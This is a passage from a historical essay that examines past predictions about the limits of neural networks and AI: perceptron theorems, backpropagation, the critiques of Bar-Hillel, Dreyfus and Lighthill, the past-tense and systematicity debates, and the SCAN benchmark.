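Connectedness, the task of telling whether a figure is all in one piece, also has an order that grows without limit as the retina grows. On a 100-by-100 retina, some association units would have to depend on many hundreds of points. Minsky and Papert gave a simpler proof for perceptrons in which each association unit covers only a small patch of the retina. The proof can be illustrated with a figure that has three long horizontal bars, one above another. At each end, a short vertical piece joins the middle bar to either the top bar or the bottom bar. If one piece goes up and the other goes down, the figure is connected. If both go up, the bottom bar is separate, and if both go down, the top bar is separate.

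No association unit covers both ends, so each end affects the total sum independently. Let S be the total sum minus the threshold when both pieces go up. Turning the left piece down adds a to S, and turning the right piece down adds b. A correct perceptron needs S ≤ 0, S + a > 0, S + b > 0 and S + a + b ≤ 0. These are the four exclusive-or conditions again, with the two ends of the figure as inputs, and they cannot all hold.

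Minsky and Papert pointed out that ordinary step-by-step programs do both tasks easily. David Block, a mathematician who had worked with Rosenblatt, replied in 1970 that people can't do them at a glance either. Nobody can see, for example, whether a newspaper photograph has an odd number of dots. This defends the perceptron as a model of human perception, which was Rosenblatt's aim, but doesn't give engineers a reason to use one.

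The book also criticised the learning theorem. A machine with finitely many settings could find a correct one by trying them all, so a guarantee of eventual success means little without a limit on how long it takes. Minsky and Papert showed that for some geometric tasks, the learning time grows faster than exponentially with the size of the retina. They thought fast learning required a machine whose structure already suited the task, though they did not oppose machine learning itself.

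### The judgement about more layers

Near the end of the book, Minsky and Papert discussed networks with several trained layers. They saw no reason to think that the perceptron's virtues would carry over, and they called it an important research problem to explain or reject "our intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile". They allowed that somebody might discover a powerful learning theorem for such machines, and they offered no proof that nobody would.

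Quotewise, a quotation site, reproduces the remarks leading up to this passage. One of them describes a real limit on networks without loops. If the units at each layer have limited order, the network can compute only tasks of finite order. With three layers and ten inputs per unit, for example, the output can depend on at most 1,000 points. But the limit disappears if the number of layers can grow with the picture. A network can find the parity of 400 points by feeding them in pairs into copies of the exclusive-or network above, then feeding the results in pairs into further copies until one answer is left. This takes nine rounds and 798 units, none with more than three inputs, whereas a perceptron needs a unit that depends on all 400 points.

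In a 1971 report to the agencies that funded their laboratory, Minsky and Papert conceded that almost nothing was known about perceptrons whose association units were themselves threshold units, but they believed such machines could do little more than perceptrons of low order. Parity is a counterexample, because such a machine can compute it for n points with n association units, each connected to every point. The k-th unit fires when at least k points are black, and the output unit weights the association units alternately +1 and −1. The sum is then 1 when the number of black points is odd and 0 when it is even.

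### Backpropagation and universal approximation

In both constructions, a person chooses the weights. Training hidden units was harder, because a threshold unit either fires or doesn't. If we raise one of the hidden unit's weights in the exclusive-or network from 1 to 1.01, none of the four answers changes, so the error doesn't show which way to move the weight.

In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published the method that made multilayer training popular, backpropagation. It replaces the jump at the threshold with a smooth curve, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z is the unit's weighted sum. Every small change in a weight now changes the output slightly. Take a network with inputs xᵢ, hidden units hⱼ, output y and target t, and let the error be E = ½(y − t)². The method first computes

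δ = (y − t) · y(1 − y),

which is the rate at which the error changes with the output unit's weighted sum. For the weight vⱼ from hidden unit j to the output, ∂E/∂vⱼ = δ · hⱼ. For the weight wᵢⱼ from input i to hidden unit j,

∂E/∂wᵢⱼ = δ · vⱼ · hⱼ(1 − hⱼ) · xᵢ.

The factor vⱼ passes the output's error back to the hidden unit in proportion to its influence. With more layers the same step repeats, so a single backward pass gives the slope that training needs for every weight. Rumelhart and his colleagues trained networks on exclusive-or and parity and wrote that Minsky and Papert's pessimism about multilayer learning had been misplaced. Minsky and Papert had imagined that a learning theorem might rescue multilayer networks, but backpropagation rescued them without one. It usually worked, but it had no guarantee like that of Rosenblatt's rule, because training can stop at weights that no small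 change improves even though better ones exist elsewhere.

In 1989 George Cybenko, and separately Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White, proved universal approximation theorems. A network with one hidden layer of smooth units can approximate any continuous function to within any tolerance throughout a closed, bounded region, if it has enough units. The theorems therefore rule out a limit on which of these functions networks can approximate when their size is unrestricted. They do not guarantee that a network of practical size will be enough, that training will find the weights, or that a network trained on some examples will be right about others. They also do not cover inputs outside the region.

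These gaps matter because the old perceptron was universal in a similar sense. It could compute any yes-or-no function if it had one association unit for every possible picture, but for pictures of 400 black-or-white points that would take about 10^120 units. Minsky and Papert had dismissed such unrestricted power as vacuous. The successful training runs were better evidence against their judgement than the 1989 theorems were.

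### Whether the book ended the research

Olazaran interviewed many of the people involved in the perceptron debate, and the dates they gave do not fit the usual story. In that story, Rosenblatt made exaggerated claims, Minsky and Papert's *Perceptrons* exposed them, and money moved to symbolic AI until the 1980s. In 1988, Papert retold the story in *One AI or Many?* as a fairy tale about two sister sciences, one natural and one artificial.

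Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford had largely stopped working on neural networks by about 1966. Widrow said that they had "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded" in training several layers. A group at the nearby Stanford Research Institute stopped at about the same time, citing the same technical problem and a shortage of money. They hired one of Minsky's students to teach them LISP, the main programming language of symbolic AI, and built a robot instead. Rosenblatt carried on, but he had failed to attract larger grants well before the book came out, as Marvin Denicoff of the Office of Naval Research recalled. Denicoff's office could offer $40,000 or $50,000. The Pentagon's research agency, ARPA, could offer millions, but Rosenblatt was not promising the applications it wanted.

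Olazaran concludes that Minsky and Papert's arguments against perceptrons were already having an effect by the mid-1960s. Minsky had criticised perceptrons in print in 1961 and quarrelled with Rosenblatt at conferences, and he and Papert published part of their analysis in *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns* (Minsky and Papert, 1967). Their book, published in 1969, cannot have caused decisions made in 1966, and it cannot by itself explain the broader funding cuts of the 1970s. Olazaran also quotes Papert, who later admitted that there was "some hostility" behind the work and that he and Minsky thought neural networks were wasting research money.

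Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, attributes the official view, that the approach had to be abandoned, to the rise of symbolic AI as an institution with its own money and authority. This explains well why people later read a guess as a proof, but less well why Widrow and the Stanford Research Institute group left the field, since by their own account they were stuck on a technical problem. They were recalling events more than twenty years old, but their accounts are consistent with what was written at the time. Widrow described his attempts at multilayer training in 1962, and the institute's Nils Nilsson wrote in 1965 that no efficient method existed.

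Some of the work continued under other names. The learning rule that Widrow and Marcian Hoff devised for single-layer networks went into antennas, echo cancellers and modems. Widrow described the signal-correcting filter in a cheap modem as a neural network with one neuron.

### The 1988 edition

Minsky and Papert added a prologue and an epilogue to *Perceptrons* in 1988, after backpropagation had revived the field. They denied that the book had halted research, and argued that progress had stopped because nobody had found a learning rule better than Rosenblatt's and because perceptrons could not represent the knowledge that some problems require. They also claimed that little of importance had changed since 1969. They thought networks trained by gradient descent succeeded on toy problems but would fail on large ones, because they would get stuck, need enormous weights or take too long. They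 expected intelligence to come from many small programs of different kinds working together.

These were fair concerns about the small networks of 1988, and the universal approximation theorems of 1989 did not resolve them. But the claim was wrong as a prediction about all later networks, because gradient descent now trains networks with billions of weights, including large language models.

The theorems of 1969 are still true, and modern networks do not contradict them because they fall outside the theorems' restrictions. The judgement that multilayer networks would be "sterile" came with no date or measure of success, but methods that now recognise speech, read images and write text are not sterile in any reasonable sense. O'Toole (2026), in *Quote Origin*, calls the judgement the greatest misjudgement in the history of modern technology. It was wrong, but that description is too harsh,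 because the two authors labelled it an intuition and asked others to test it.

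## Machine translation, chess and the first AI winter, 1960 to 1974

In the 1960s and early 1970s, critics of the symbolic programs that displaced the perceptron argued that computers would not translate well, play strong chess or cope with everyday problems. They were mostly looking at programs whose rules people had written by hand, and a correct prediction about such programs is little evidence about a network that learns from examples. But some critics made claims about computers in general, and those claims cover neural networks too, since a neural network is a program on an ordinary digital computer.

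### The box in the pen

In 1954 IBM and Georgetown University demonstrated a program that translated 49 selected Russian sentences into English with a vocabulary of 250 words. Newspapers were enthusiastic, and the US government paid for a decade of research. In *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960), the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel called the goal "just a dream which will not come true in the foreseeable future".

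Bar-Hillel's example is a short story about a boy who looks for his toy box and finds it: "The box was in the pen." If "pen" can mean only a writing tool or an enclosure where small children play, every reader chooses the enclosure, because a toy box fits into a playpen but not into a writing pen. Readers make this choice because they know the sizes of things, which they did not learn from a dictionary or grammar. Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would let a computer make the same choice.

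The mathematician Warren Weaver had suggested in 1949 that a machine could determine the meaning of a word from enough of the words around it. Bar-Hillel replied that this works only for a reader who already understands the subject. A program that links "inkstand" with writing will translate "The pen was in the inkstand" correctly but get "The inkstand was in the pen" wrong.

When colleagues asked why nobody could simply give the machine the missing knowledge, he answered that this would take a universal encyclopedia, and that even an encyclopedia would not be enough. Someone who knows that a room contains exactly eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, and so on without end. People infer these facts when they need them, and nobody had a serious proposal for making a machine do the same.

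He also warned against extrapolating from early progress. He estimated that a twenty-word Russian sentence might have tens of thousands of possible word-by-word renderings in English. If a program settles sixteen of the words and leaves three options for each of the other four, only 81 (3⁴) renderings remain. The job looks almost finished, but the last four words may take many times the effort of the first sixteen, and he thought programs would never be able to handle a few per cent of cases.

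Bar-Hillel did not know how often such sentences occur, and he accepted that a whole scientific article might contain none. But he concluded that even occasional cases meant a translation service claiming human quality would need a person to correct its output. He wanted researchers to stop waiting for full automation and build systems in which people and machines worked together.

Margaret Masterman (1959), of the Cambridge Language Research Unit, answered an early version of Bar-Hillel's argument by defending only the more modest goal of "reasonably idiomatic" automatic translation. She proposed to find what his problem sentences had in common and deal with that. Oettinger (1963), who had built an early mechanical dictionary at Harvard, agreed with the main outlines of Bar-Hillel's criticism.

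In 1964 the US National Research Council set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) to assess machine translation. In its 1966 report, the committee concluded that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation, and that useful machine translation was not in prospect. The government, which had spent about $20 million on the field, then withdrew nearly all its support. The committee had judged the value of existing systems, not proved a permanent limit, and it favoured continued research on language and computers.

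### How long the translation prediction held

Bar-Hillel's two predictions had different outcomes. He was right, on any ordinary reading, that fully automatic translation would not match a professional's "in the foreseeable future", since for general text it remained visibly worse for more than fifty years. Narrow subjects were an exception. From 1977 a Canadian system, METEO, translated weather bulletins into French with little correction, because the bulletins use a small vocabulary and many stock phrases.

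The claim about every "imaginable program" was wrong. Neural translation systems, which came into wide use around 2016, learn from large collections of translated text. When the transformer, introduced in 2017 as a translation system, processes "pen", attention brings in information from "toy", "box" and "in" and their order, so the network can treat a box in a pen differently from a pen in a box. Nobody has to write down the sizes of boxes and pens, because training adjusts the weights to reflect how people write about them. Current LLMs translate the sentence correctly. That is weak evidence by itself, because the example is famous enough to be in their training data, but they also handle new sentences of the same kind.

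Bar-Hillel was therefore right that translation needs knowledge of the world, but he wrongly assumed that people would have to enter it. He had also considered statistical methods, so his mistake can't be entirely excused by saying that he was discussing hand-written rules. *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960), which includes his demonstration as an appendix, has a section against the "overestimation of statistics".

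Whether machines have reached Bar-Hillel's standard of quality is harder to decide. In 2018 researchers at Microsoft announced that their system matched professional translators on Chinese news, based on ratings of single sentences. Samuel Läubli and two colleagues then asked professional translators to rate whole documents, and the raters preferred the human versions, so the wider context that Bar-Hillel had emphasised still made a difference.

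In 2025 and 2026, LLMs translate ordinary text between widely used languages well enough that many people read the output uncorrected. They do worse in languages with little written text, and people still check translations where an error could have serious consequences. His prediction no longer holds for much everyday text, but it does still hold if "high quality" means that no kind of document needs a human corrector.

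### Dreyfus and unwritten knowledge

Bar-Hillel thought machines lacked facts, but the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1965), in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, thought that adding facts would not help, because human skill depends on a sense of what matters that nobody has turned into rules. RAND, a research organisation in California, had hired him to evaluate the AI work of Allen Newell and Herbert Simon (Brey, 2001). Dreyfus found that work on game playing, problem solving and translation had quickly succeeded on simple cases and then stagnated. Pattern recognition had no such early success, and it had also fallen short of researchers' predictions.

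One of Dreyfus's examples is betting on a horse race. The horse's age, jockey and past results are usually enough to go by, but occasionally the decisive fact is that the horse is allergic to goldenrod or that the jockey has just quarrelled with the owner. A program that checks every fact that might be relevant never finishes, while one with a fixed list sometimes omits the decisive one. Dreyfus argued that people avoid this dilemma because such possibilities stay at the edge of their awareness until they become relevant.

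A programmer could add a second program to decide what is relevant, but that program would need its own standard of relevance, and so would a third program that supplied that standard. When Newell, Simon and their colleague J. C. Shaw wrote a program to solve logic problems, they stopped this regress by sorting twelve operations by hand into eight essential and four inessential ones. Dreyfus objected that this sorting was the part that required intelligence.

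Dreyfus developed the argument further in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). He now argued that everyday competence depends on having a body and growing up among human practices, and that this background is know-how that a list of facts cannot capture. He reissued the book in 1992 as *What Computers Still Can't Do*.

Dreyfus's defenders say he was right about the symbolic programs of his day, and the historian Daniel Crevier has written that time proved some of Dreyfus's comments accurate. The programs stalled where he said they would, on ordinary language and messy, open-ended problems. In 2007 Dreyfus said that he had won and that his opponents had given up.

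But Dreyfus's claim was broader than this defence suggests. In 1965 he argued that no digital program could translate natural language, solve riddles or recognise distorted patterns. These activities would need "computers of an entirely different sort", whose only existing prototype was the brain. He quoted Claude Shannon's suggestion of a computer that worked with patterns and vague similarities and whose single components had no easily described function, which describes a neural network fairly well. Dreyfus expected such a machine to be non-digital, but today's neural networks do all three activities on digital chips. His argument assumed that a digital computer can use only information that somebody has already divided into explicit, unambiguous facts. A trained network receives explicit numbers, but no programmer specifies which of them matter.

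### What Dreyfus said about chess

People often say that Dreyfus claimed no computer would ever play good chess. What he wrote in 1965 is less tidy:

- No program could yet play even amateur chess. This was a report on the programs of the time. He mentioned that the program by Newell, Shaw and Simon had lost to a ten-year-old beginner in 1960.
- A program that saves time by ignoring some moves will sometimes ignore the winning one, so "there will always be games that people can win and machines cannot".
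- For a finite game like chess this objection is "only" practical, because a machine could in principle calculate everything.
- Writing chess programs that imitate a human player's overall judgement of a position is "doomed to failure".
- Only experiments could show how far faster machines and better rules would get.

Dreyfus's statements amount to a prediction that chess programs would stay weak, though he gave no date or playing strength. He based this on how people play. Newell, Shaw and Simon themselves estimated that a human player considers fewer than 100 positions before a move. Dreyfus argued that the player first notices a promising area of the board and only then starts to count out moves, and that computers could do only the counting.

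In 1967 Dreyfus played Mac Hack VI, a chess program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT, and lost. *The chess game “Hubert Dreyfus vs. Mac Hack Ⅵ” (1967) annotated* analyses the game move by move. The result showed that his report on the state of chess programs was out of date within two years, but not that computers could beat strong players, because he was only an amateur. Mac Hack also used hand-written rules of thumb to choose which moves to examine, an approach from which Dreyfus had expected little.

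In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, which examined around 200 million positions a second, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½. The match supports Dreyfus's view that computers and people play differently, but refutes his view that the human way of playing is necessary. Kasparov won one of the six games, so people could still win games against the best chess computers at that time, but for practical purposes they no longer can. Deep Blue was mostly a search program, so its victory is very little evidence about neural networks.

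### Lighthill and the combinatorial explosion

In the *Lighthill Report* (1973), the Cambridge mathematician James Lighthill reviewed AI for Britain's Science Research Council after two months of reading and discussion. He saw useful work in practical automation and in computer models of the brain. He was scathing about the research meant to connect the two, which he labelled "building robots" and took to include general problem solving and chess. He blamed the disappointments mainly on researchers' failure to recognise the combinatorial explosion.

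Suppose a program has 10 choices at each step of a problem and can check a million sequences of choices a second. Checking every six-step sequence takes one second. Checking every twelve-step sequence takes more than eleven days, and every eighteen-step sequence over 30,000 years. A computer a thousand times faster can look only three steps further in the same time, so better hardware alone helps little.

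The usual remedy is a heuristic, a rule of thumb that discards unpromising choices. If it keeps 3 of the 10 choices at each step, twelve steps leave 3¹², or 531,441, sequences, which the program can check in about half a second. But the rule may discard the right answer. Lighthill objected instead that the rules came from people. He wrote that chess programs had reached the standard of an English county club player because they used human knowledge of what makes a position good, while the computer contributed speed.

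The council published Lighthill's report together with four replies. Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, replied that AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion for years and that their work aimed to find good heuristics. He thought nobody could yet know how far heuristics would go, and he called Lighthill's pessimism about large stores of knowledge almost "an act of faith". The computer scientist Roger Needham broadly agreed with Lighthill. Christopher Longuet-Higgins, who worked on theoretical psychology at Edinburgh, agreed with much of the criticism but thought AI's real value lay in precise, testable models of human thought. Donald Michie, who led the machine intelligence group at Edinburgh, complained that Lighthill had not asked the leading American researchers for their views. He compared experimental robots to wind tunnels, which engineers build to test theories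 of flight. In his separate *Review of “Artificial Intelligence”*, McCarthy, like Sutherland, wrote that the field had recognised the problem from the beginning.

Lighthill refused to speculate beyond the year 2000. He reported a general view that no highly general system able to learn and to handle a large body of knowledge would appear in the 20th century, and none did. He expected AI to break up into separate applied fields within 25 years, which did not happen. He also wrote that recognising handwriting appeared "completely out of reach", yet by the late 1990s neural networks were reading handwritten cheques for banks. He noted that nobody considered learning programs applicable to chess "at present". In 2017 AlphaZero, a program that combines a neural network with search, learned to judge chess positions by playing against itself, without a heuristic supplied by people.

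### The cuts

Lighthill's report badly damaged confidence in AI among British academics and funders. Research continued at a few universities, including Edinburgh and Sussex, but large-scale public funding returned only in 1983, with the government's Alvey programme. Even Sutherland, who defended the field, had written that Britain had too few first-class researchers to justify spending a large sum at once.

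The change began earlier in the United States, so Lighthill cannot have started it there. The Mansfield Amendment of 1969 required the Pentagon's research agency to fund work with a direct military purpose. The agency had hoped for a system that would obey a pilot's spoken commands, but Carnegie Mellon University's system understood speech only if the words came in a particular order. In 1974 the agency cancelled a contract worth $3 million a year, and by then money for AI was hard to find.

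Whether this was a winter depends on how it is measured, because funding fell at the large laboratories while interest in the field kept growing. The historian Thomas Haigh found that membership of the main American association for AI researchers grew from 1,241 in 1973 to about 3,500 in mid-1978.

### The optimists' forecasts

In November 1957 Simon made four forecasts for the next ten years, which Dreyfus quotes in full. Simon and Minsky later made broader ones.

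| Forecast | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1957: a computer will be world chess champion, unless the rules bar it | 1967 | Failed; a computer first beat the champion in a match in 1997 |
| Simon, 1957: a computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | 1967 | Failed |
| Simon, 1957: critics will accept a computer's music as having considerable aesthetic value | 1967 | No clear success, and no agreed test |
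| Simon, 1957: most theories in psychology will be programs or statements about programs | 1967 | Failed as worded |
| Simon, 1965: machines will be able to do any work a man can do | 1985 | Failed |
| Minsky, 1967: the problem of creating AI will be substantially solved within a generation | 1990s | Failed |
| Minsky, 1970: a machine will have the general intelligence of an average person | 1973 to 1978 | Failed |

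The last entry comes from a *Life* magazine article that Minsky said misquoted him, so it should count less against him. The psychology forecast was partly right, because Lighthill reported a consensus that computer models had changed how psychologists approached their problems.

People could claim success for the theorem forecast on weak evidence. Herbert Gelernter's geometry program found a short proof that an isosceles triangle has two equal angles, and a reviewer wrote that the greatest mathematicians of 2,000 years had missed it, but Dreyfus traced the proof to Pappus, who lived around 300 AD. Gelernter wrote in 1960 that hardly any expert would dispute that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years, but machines were not doing so by then.

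Simon's chess forecast was thirty years too early, but he specified a task, a standard and a date, so it had clearly failed by 1967. Dreyfus gave neither a date nor a playing strength, and people still argue about whether Mac Hack proved him wrong.

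## The dispute over rules and neural networks in cognitive science, from 1986

In 1957 Simon forecast that most psychological theories would soon be programs. By the 1980s many cognitive scientists did think of the mind as a kind of program, a set of rules operating on symbols, and the revival of neural networks produced a rival theory. The two sides argued about how children learn the English past tense, why anyone who understands one sentence also understands certain others, and whether a network shown only some cases can learn a rule that holds for all of them. A network could be useful even if it failed as a theory of the mind, but the critics also said that certain networks could not learn certain things, and researchers have been testing those claims ever since.

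### The English past tense

Many children first say "came", later say "comed", and finally go back to "came". They also add "-ed" to invented verbs. The usual explanation was that children memorise words, then discover a rule and at first apply it too widely. In 1986, Rumelhart and McClelland's *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs* presented a network that went through the same stages without being given a rule.

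The network had 460 input units for the verb's stem, 460 output units for its past tense, and one layer of trainable connections between them. Rumelhart had just helped popularise backpropagation, but this network used Rosenblatt's older perceptron rule. To represent words of different lengths with a fixed set of units, Rumelhart and McClelland split each word into overlapping triples of sounds. For example, "came" becomes #-k-ay, k-ay-m and ay-m-#, where # marks the edge of the word. Each triple switched on units for combinations of phonetic properties, such as a vowel between two consonants that block the flow of air through the mouth.

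They trained the network on ten very common verbs, eight of them irregular, for ten passes. Then they added 410 less common verbs, 334 of them regular, and ran 190 more passes through the whole set. Because most of the verbs were now regular, training shifted the shared weights towards adding "-ed". For about 20 passes, forms like "comed" scored higher than the correct forms of the common irregular verbs. Finer adjustments to the weights then accommodated the irregular verbs.

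Rumelhart and McClelland held back another 86 verbs to test the network on words it had never seen. It got over 90% of the phonetic features right but was less accurate on whole words. The correct past tense was the only strong response for 48 of the 72 regular verbs, and for six others, including "jump", no response was strong enough to count. The network produced "wept" and "clung", alongside "weeped" and "clinged", but it also turned "mail" into "membled".

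In *On Language and Connectionism* (1988), Pinker and Prince called the model a tour de force but listed its faults, some of which came from the triples. In Oykangand, an Australian language, *algal* means "straight" and *algalgal* means "ramrod straight", but both words contain the same triples, so the network cannot distinguish them. "Slit" and "silt" have the same sounds in a different order but no triple in common, so the network treats them as unrelated. Because the network receives only sounds, it must give "ring" and "wring" the same past tense.

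Pinker and Prince also objected that the network could easily learn rules found in no human language, such as pronouncing every word backwards. They rejected its explanation of "comed" because that explanation depended on the switch from mostly irregular to mostly regular verbs, whereas the proportion of regular verbs that children hear stays about the same. In their own theory, a child memorises the irregular forms and uses a rule for everything else, and a memorised form such as "went" blocks the rule.

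Pinker and Prince wrote that many of the model's faults followed from central features of the neural-network approach, and that researchers could repair them only by copying the symbolic theory, if at all.

In *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory* (2018), Kirov and Cotterell tested this with a design from machine translation. One recurrent network reads the sounds of the stem in order, and a second produces the past tense one sound at a time, using attention to look back at the stem. This design does not need triples. They used 4,039 verbs, 168 of them irregular, and kept a tenth for the final test. They compared the network with a program by Adam Albright and Bruce Hayes that learns explicit rules.

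| | Regular verbs in training | Irregular verbs in training | New regular verbs | New irregular verbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 99.9% | 97.6% | 98.9% | 28.6% |
| Rule learner | 99.9% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The low score on new irregular verbs is not a serious fault, because the network made mistakes like "throwed", which a person who had never heard "threw" would probably make too. Kirov and Cotterell contrast its results with Pinker and Prince's estimate that the 1986 network got about 67% of verbs right. For the same share of new regular verbs, 48 out of 72, the 1986 network gave only one strong response, and it was correct. Kirov and Cotterell wrongly state that Rumelhart and McClelland had tested no new verbs, but the improvement is still large.

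The new network therefore refutes the claim that neural networks cannot learn the past tense without explicit rules, unless what it learned counts as a rule. Kirov and Cotterell deliberately avoided that question. Their network still gives the verbs "write" and "right", which sound alike, the same past tense, though a label on the input could separate them. They also concede that it could probably learn to reverse words. A learner flexible enough to acquire any pattern does not explain why languages use only some of them, an objection that applies to learning in general.

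It is less clear whether the network learns as children do. Kirov and Cotterell kept the training verbs the same throughout and found no general dip in accuracy, but the network's answers for individual verbs changed back and forth. For example, it produced "clinged", "clung", "cling" and "clinged" again before it settled on "clung". Its probabilities also matched the past tenses that people had given for invented verbs slightly better than the rule learner's scores did.

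This last result did not hold up when Corkery, Matusevych and Goldwater (2019), in *Are we there yet?*, trained the same design repeatedly from different random starting weights. All the copies learned the real verbs, but for regular forms of the invented verbs their correlation with people's answers ranged from 0.15 to 0.56. Treating 50 copies as 50 speakers and pooling their answers still gave a worse fit than Albright and Hayes's rules.

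Even that did not confirm Pinker and Prince's theory. Albright and Hayes's program has many versions of the "-ed" rule and rates some as more reliable than others, depending on the sounds of the verb, and people's answers varied in the same way. A single rule that treats all verbs alike does not predict this. McClelland and Patterson add that children acquire the regular past tense gradually and that the meaning of a verb affects it too. Looking back after 25 years, Seidenberg and Plaut thought it was unclear which side had won.

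### Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma

In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn published a more general argument. Anyone who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John", a property they called systematicity. A symbolic system has this property because it builds both sentences from the same words by the same rule. But one could build a network that handles the first sentence and not the second, so a network architecture alone does not explain why people always understand both.

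*Large Language Models are not Models of Natural Language* (Veres, 2022) restates the argument with an example from logic. A symbolic system that can infer P from "P and Q" can do so however long or unfamiliar P and Q are, because the rule depends only on the form of the statement. A network that learns the inference from examples relies on the statistics of those examples, so it may fail when P and Q are new.

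Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that a neural network without structured symbols leaves systematicity unexplained, while one that contains them is just one way of building a symbolic system. In the second case, they argued, psychologists can study the symbolic system without studying the network, just as one can study a program without studying the chip that runs it.

The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky replied that a network can represent structure without keeping symbols in separate places. In his scheme each word is a list of numbers, and so is each role in the sentence. Let J and M stand for John and Mary, and let a and b stand for the roles of lover and loved. The network represents "John loves Mary" as

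T = J ⊗ a + M ⊗ b,

where ⊗ means multiplying every number in one list by every number in the other. If a and b are perpendicular and have length 1, multiplying T by a gives

T · a = J(a·a) + M(b·a) = J,

so the network can recover who does the loving. "Mary loves John" is M ⊗ a + J ⊗ b, which needs no new ingredients. In general every unit carries a bit of both names, so no part of the network holds the symbol "John".

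Fodor and Brian McLaughlin answered in 1990 that the names are not really present in T, so they cannot cause anything, and that nothing forces a network to use this scheme. The philosopher Kenneth Aizawa and others have pointed out that nothing forces a symbolic system to be systematic either, since a grammar could store "John loves Mary" as a single unit and have no way to form "Mary loves John". Others deny that people are as systematic as the argument requires. Millière describes this reply as a refusal to hold networks to a higher standard than humans.

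The dilemma implies that there is no particular reason to expect an ordinary network, trained on examples with no symbols built in, to be systematic. It does not predict that networks will fail, because a successful one might be implementing a symbolic system. By 2017 researchers had tested small networks for systematicity many times, with mixed results.

### SCAN

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, examined the question in the recurrent networks then used for machine translation. They created SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands made from 13 words, each with one correct translation into a series of actions. For example, "jump opposite left and walk thrice" means LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK. They tested 180 versions of the networks on commands they had held back from training.

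| Commands held back | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| A random fifth of all commands | 99.8% |
| Commands that need 24 to 48 actions, after training on up to 22 | 20.8% |
| All combinations with "turn left", after training on "turn left" alone | 90.3% |
| All combinations with "jump", after training on "jump" alone | 1.2% |

In the last two tests, the training data still included every combination of the other verbs, such as "walk twice" and "run opposite left". The results differ so much because the action LTURN also occurs in other commands. "Walk left" means LTURN WALK, so the training data included LTURN in many settings, but JUMP only by itself. Inside one network, the activity for "run" resembled that for "look", with a similarity of 0.73 on a scale where 1 means identical. The closest match for "jump" was "run", at only 0.15. The network did not represent "jump" as similar to the other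 verbs, so its training on "run twice" did not help it with "jump twice".

The networks improved slowly as more combinations of "jump" were added to their training. The best network got 38.3% of the remaining combinations right after training on eight, and 88.4% after training on 32. Lake and Baroni suspected that a person would need no such examples. Even networks that succeeded with "turn left" made odd errors. One handled "jump right and turn left twice" but failed on "jump right and turn left".

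SCAN shows that these networks, trained from scratch on these commands, did not learn the general rule. But the training data did not clearly call for it. *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) pointed out that "jump" never combined with anything in the training data, and that the networks had learned this bias. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argued that SCAN does not necessarily test strong generalisation. *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018) tested new combinations, such as "jump around right", of words that the networks had already seen in other combinations. It found more generalisation, but no sign of a consistent rule.

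Changing the design also helped. The 2019 network, which processes word order separately from word meaning, did substantially better than earlier recurrent networks. Convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter at every position, also did better than those earlier networks. However, *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) reports that the convolutional networks made unsystematic errors, so they had not fully mastered any of the rules.

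In 2022 Denny Zhou and colleagues at Google gave a large language model 14 worked examples that showed how to split a command into parts and translate them in order. The model got at least 99% of SCAN right, including the long action sequences. This is weaker evidence about learning than it seems, because people had written the method into the examples and SCAN had been online for years. But it does show that a neural language model can produce long sequences correctly.

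### Learning to be systematic

Lake and Baroni had suggested in their first SCAN paper that networks might learn to be systematic through practice on many related tasks. In 2023 they reported in *Nature* that this worked. They trained a standard transformer on many small artificial languages, each with its own grammar. In each task the network was given a few instructions with their meanings and had to interpret a new instruction in the same language. Words changed meaning from task to task, so the network could not rely on memorised meanings and had to infer from the examples which word named an item and which meant, say, "repeat three times". After training, it could do this for a new language without any change to its weights.

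People given the same kind of puzzle followed the rules about four times in five, as the network did, and both made similar mistakes, such as translating an instruction one word at a time. The method also solved the "jump" test in SCAN. Since the transformer had no built-in rules for combining words, these results refute the view that a standard network cannot learn to be systematic.

The study is open to two objections. The experimenters wrote the grammars behind the training tasks, so the network had far more direct practice at combining words by rule than any child gets. Its skill also did not extend far beyond the kind of problem it had practised, since it still failed SCAN's test of long action sequences. In 2025 Tim Woydt and colleagues argued that such networks succeed only in a narrow version of the task, if at all, and that no network had yet learned to combine ideas systematically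 in the way people do. This narrowness matters for a claim about human-like thought, but it doesn't show that broader training would fail.

### Copying odd numbers

In 1998 Gary Marcus, who had studied with Pinker, published an experiment in which he trained a network to copy binary numbers. He trained it only on even numbers, which end in 0, with examples such as 0100 → 0100 and 1010 → 1010. People who have seen these examples and are then given an odd number such as 1111 answer 1111, but the network produced 1110. The experiment is so simple that the reason for this failure can be worked out by hand.

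Suppose the network has four input units and four output units, with no hidden layer. The last output unit puts its weighted sum through the smooth curve that backpropagation uses. The sum is

z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄.

Backpropagation changes each weight in proportion to the input it multiplies. The last digit x₄ is 0 in every training example, so w₄ never moves from its random starting value. The correct output is also 0 every time, so training pushes b down until the unit's output stays near 0. If b ends at −6, w₁, w₂ and w₃ end near zero, and w₄ started at 0.1, then the input 1111 gives a z of about −5.9 and an output of about 0.003, which counts as 0.

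The other three output units have learned to copy, but that doesn't help the last one, because each output unit has its own weights. Adding a hidden layer wouldn't help either, because the last output unit would still have its own incoming weights, and training would only have adjusted them to produce 0.

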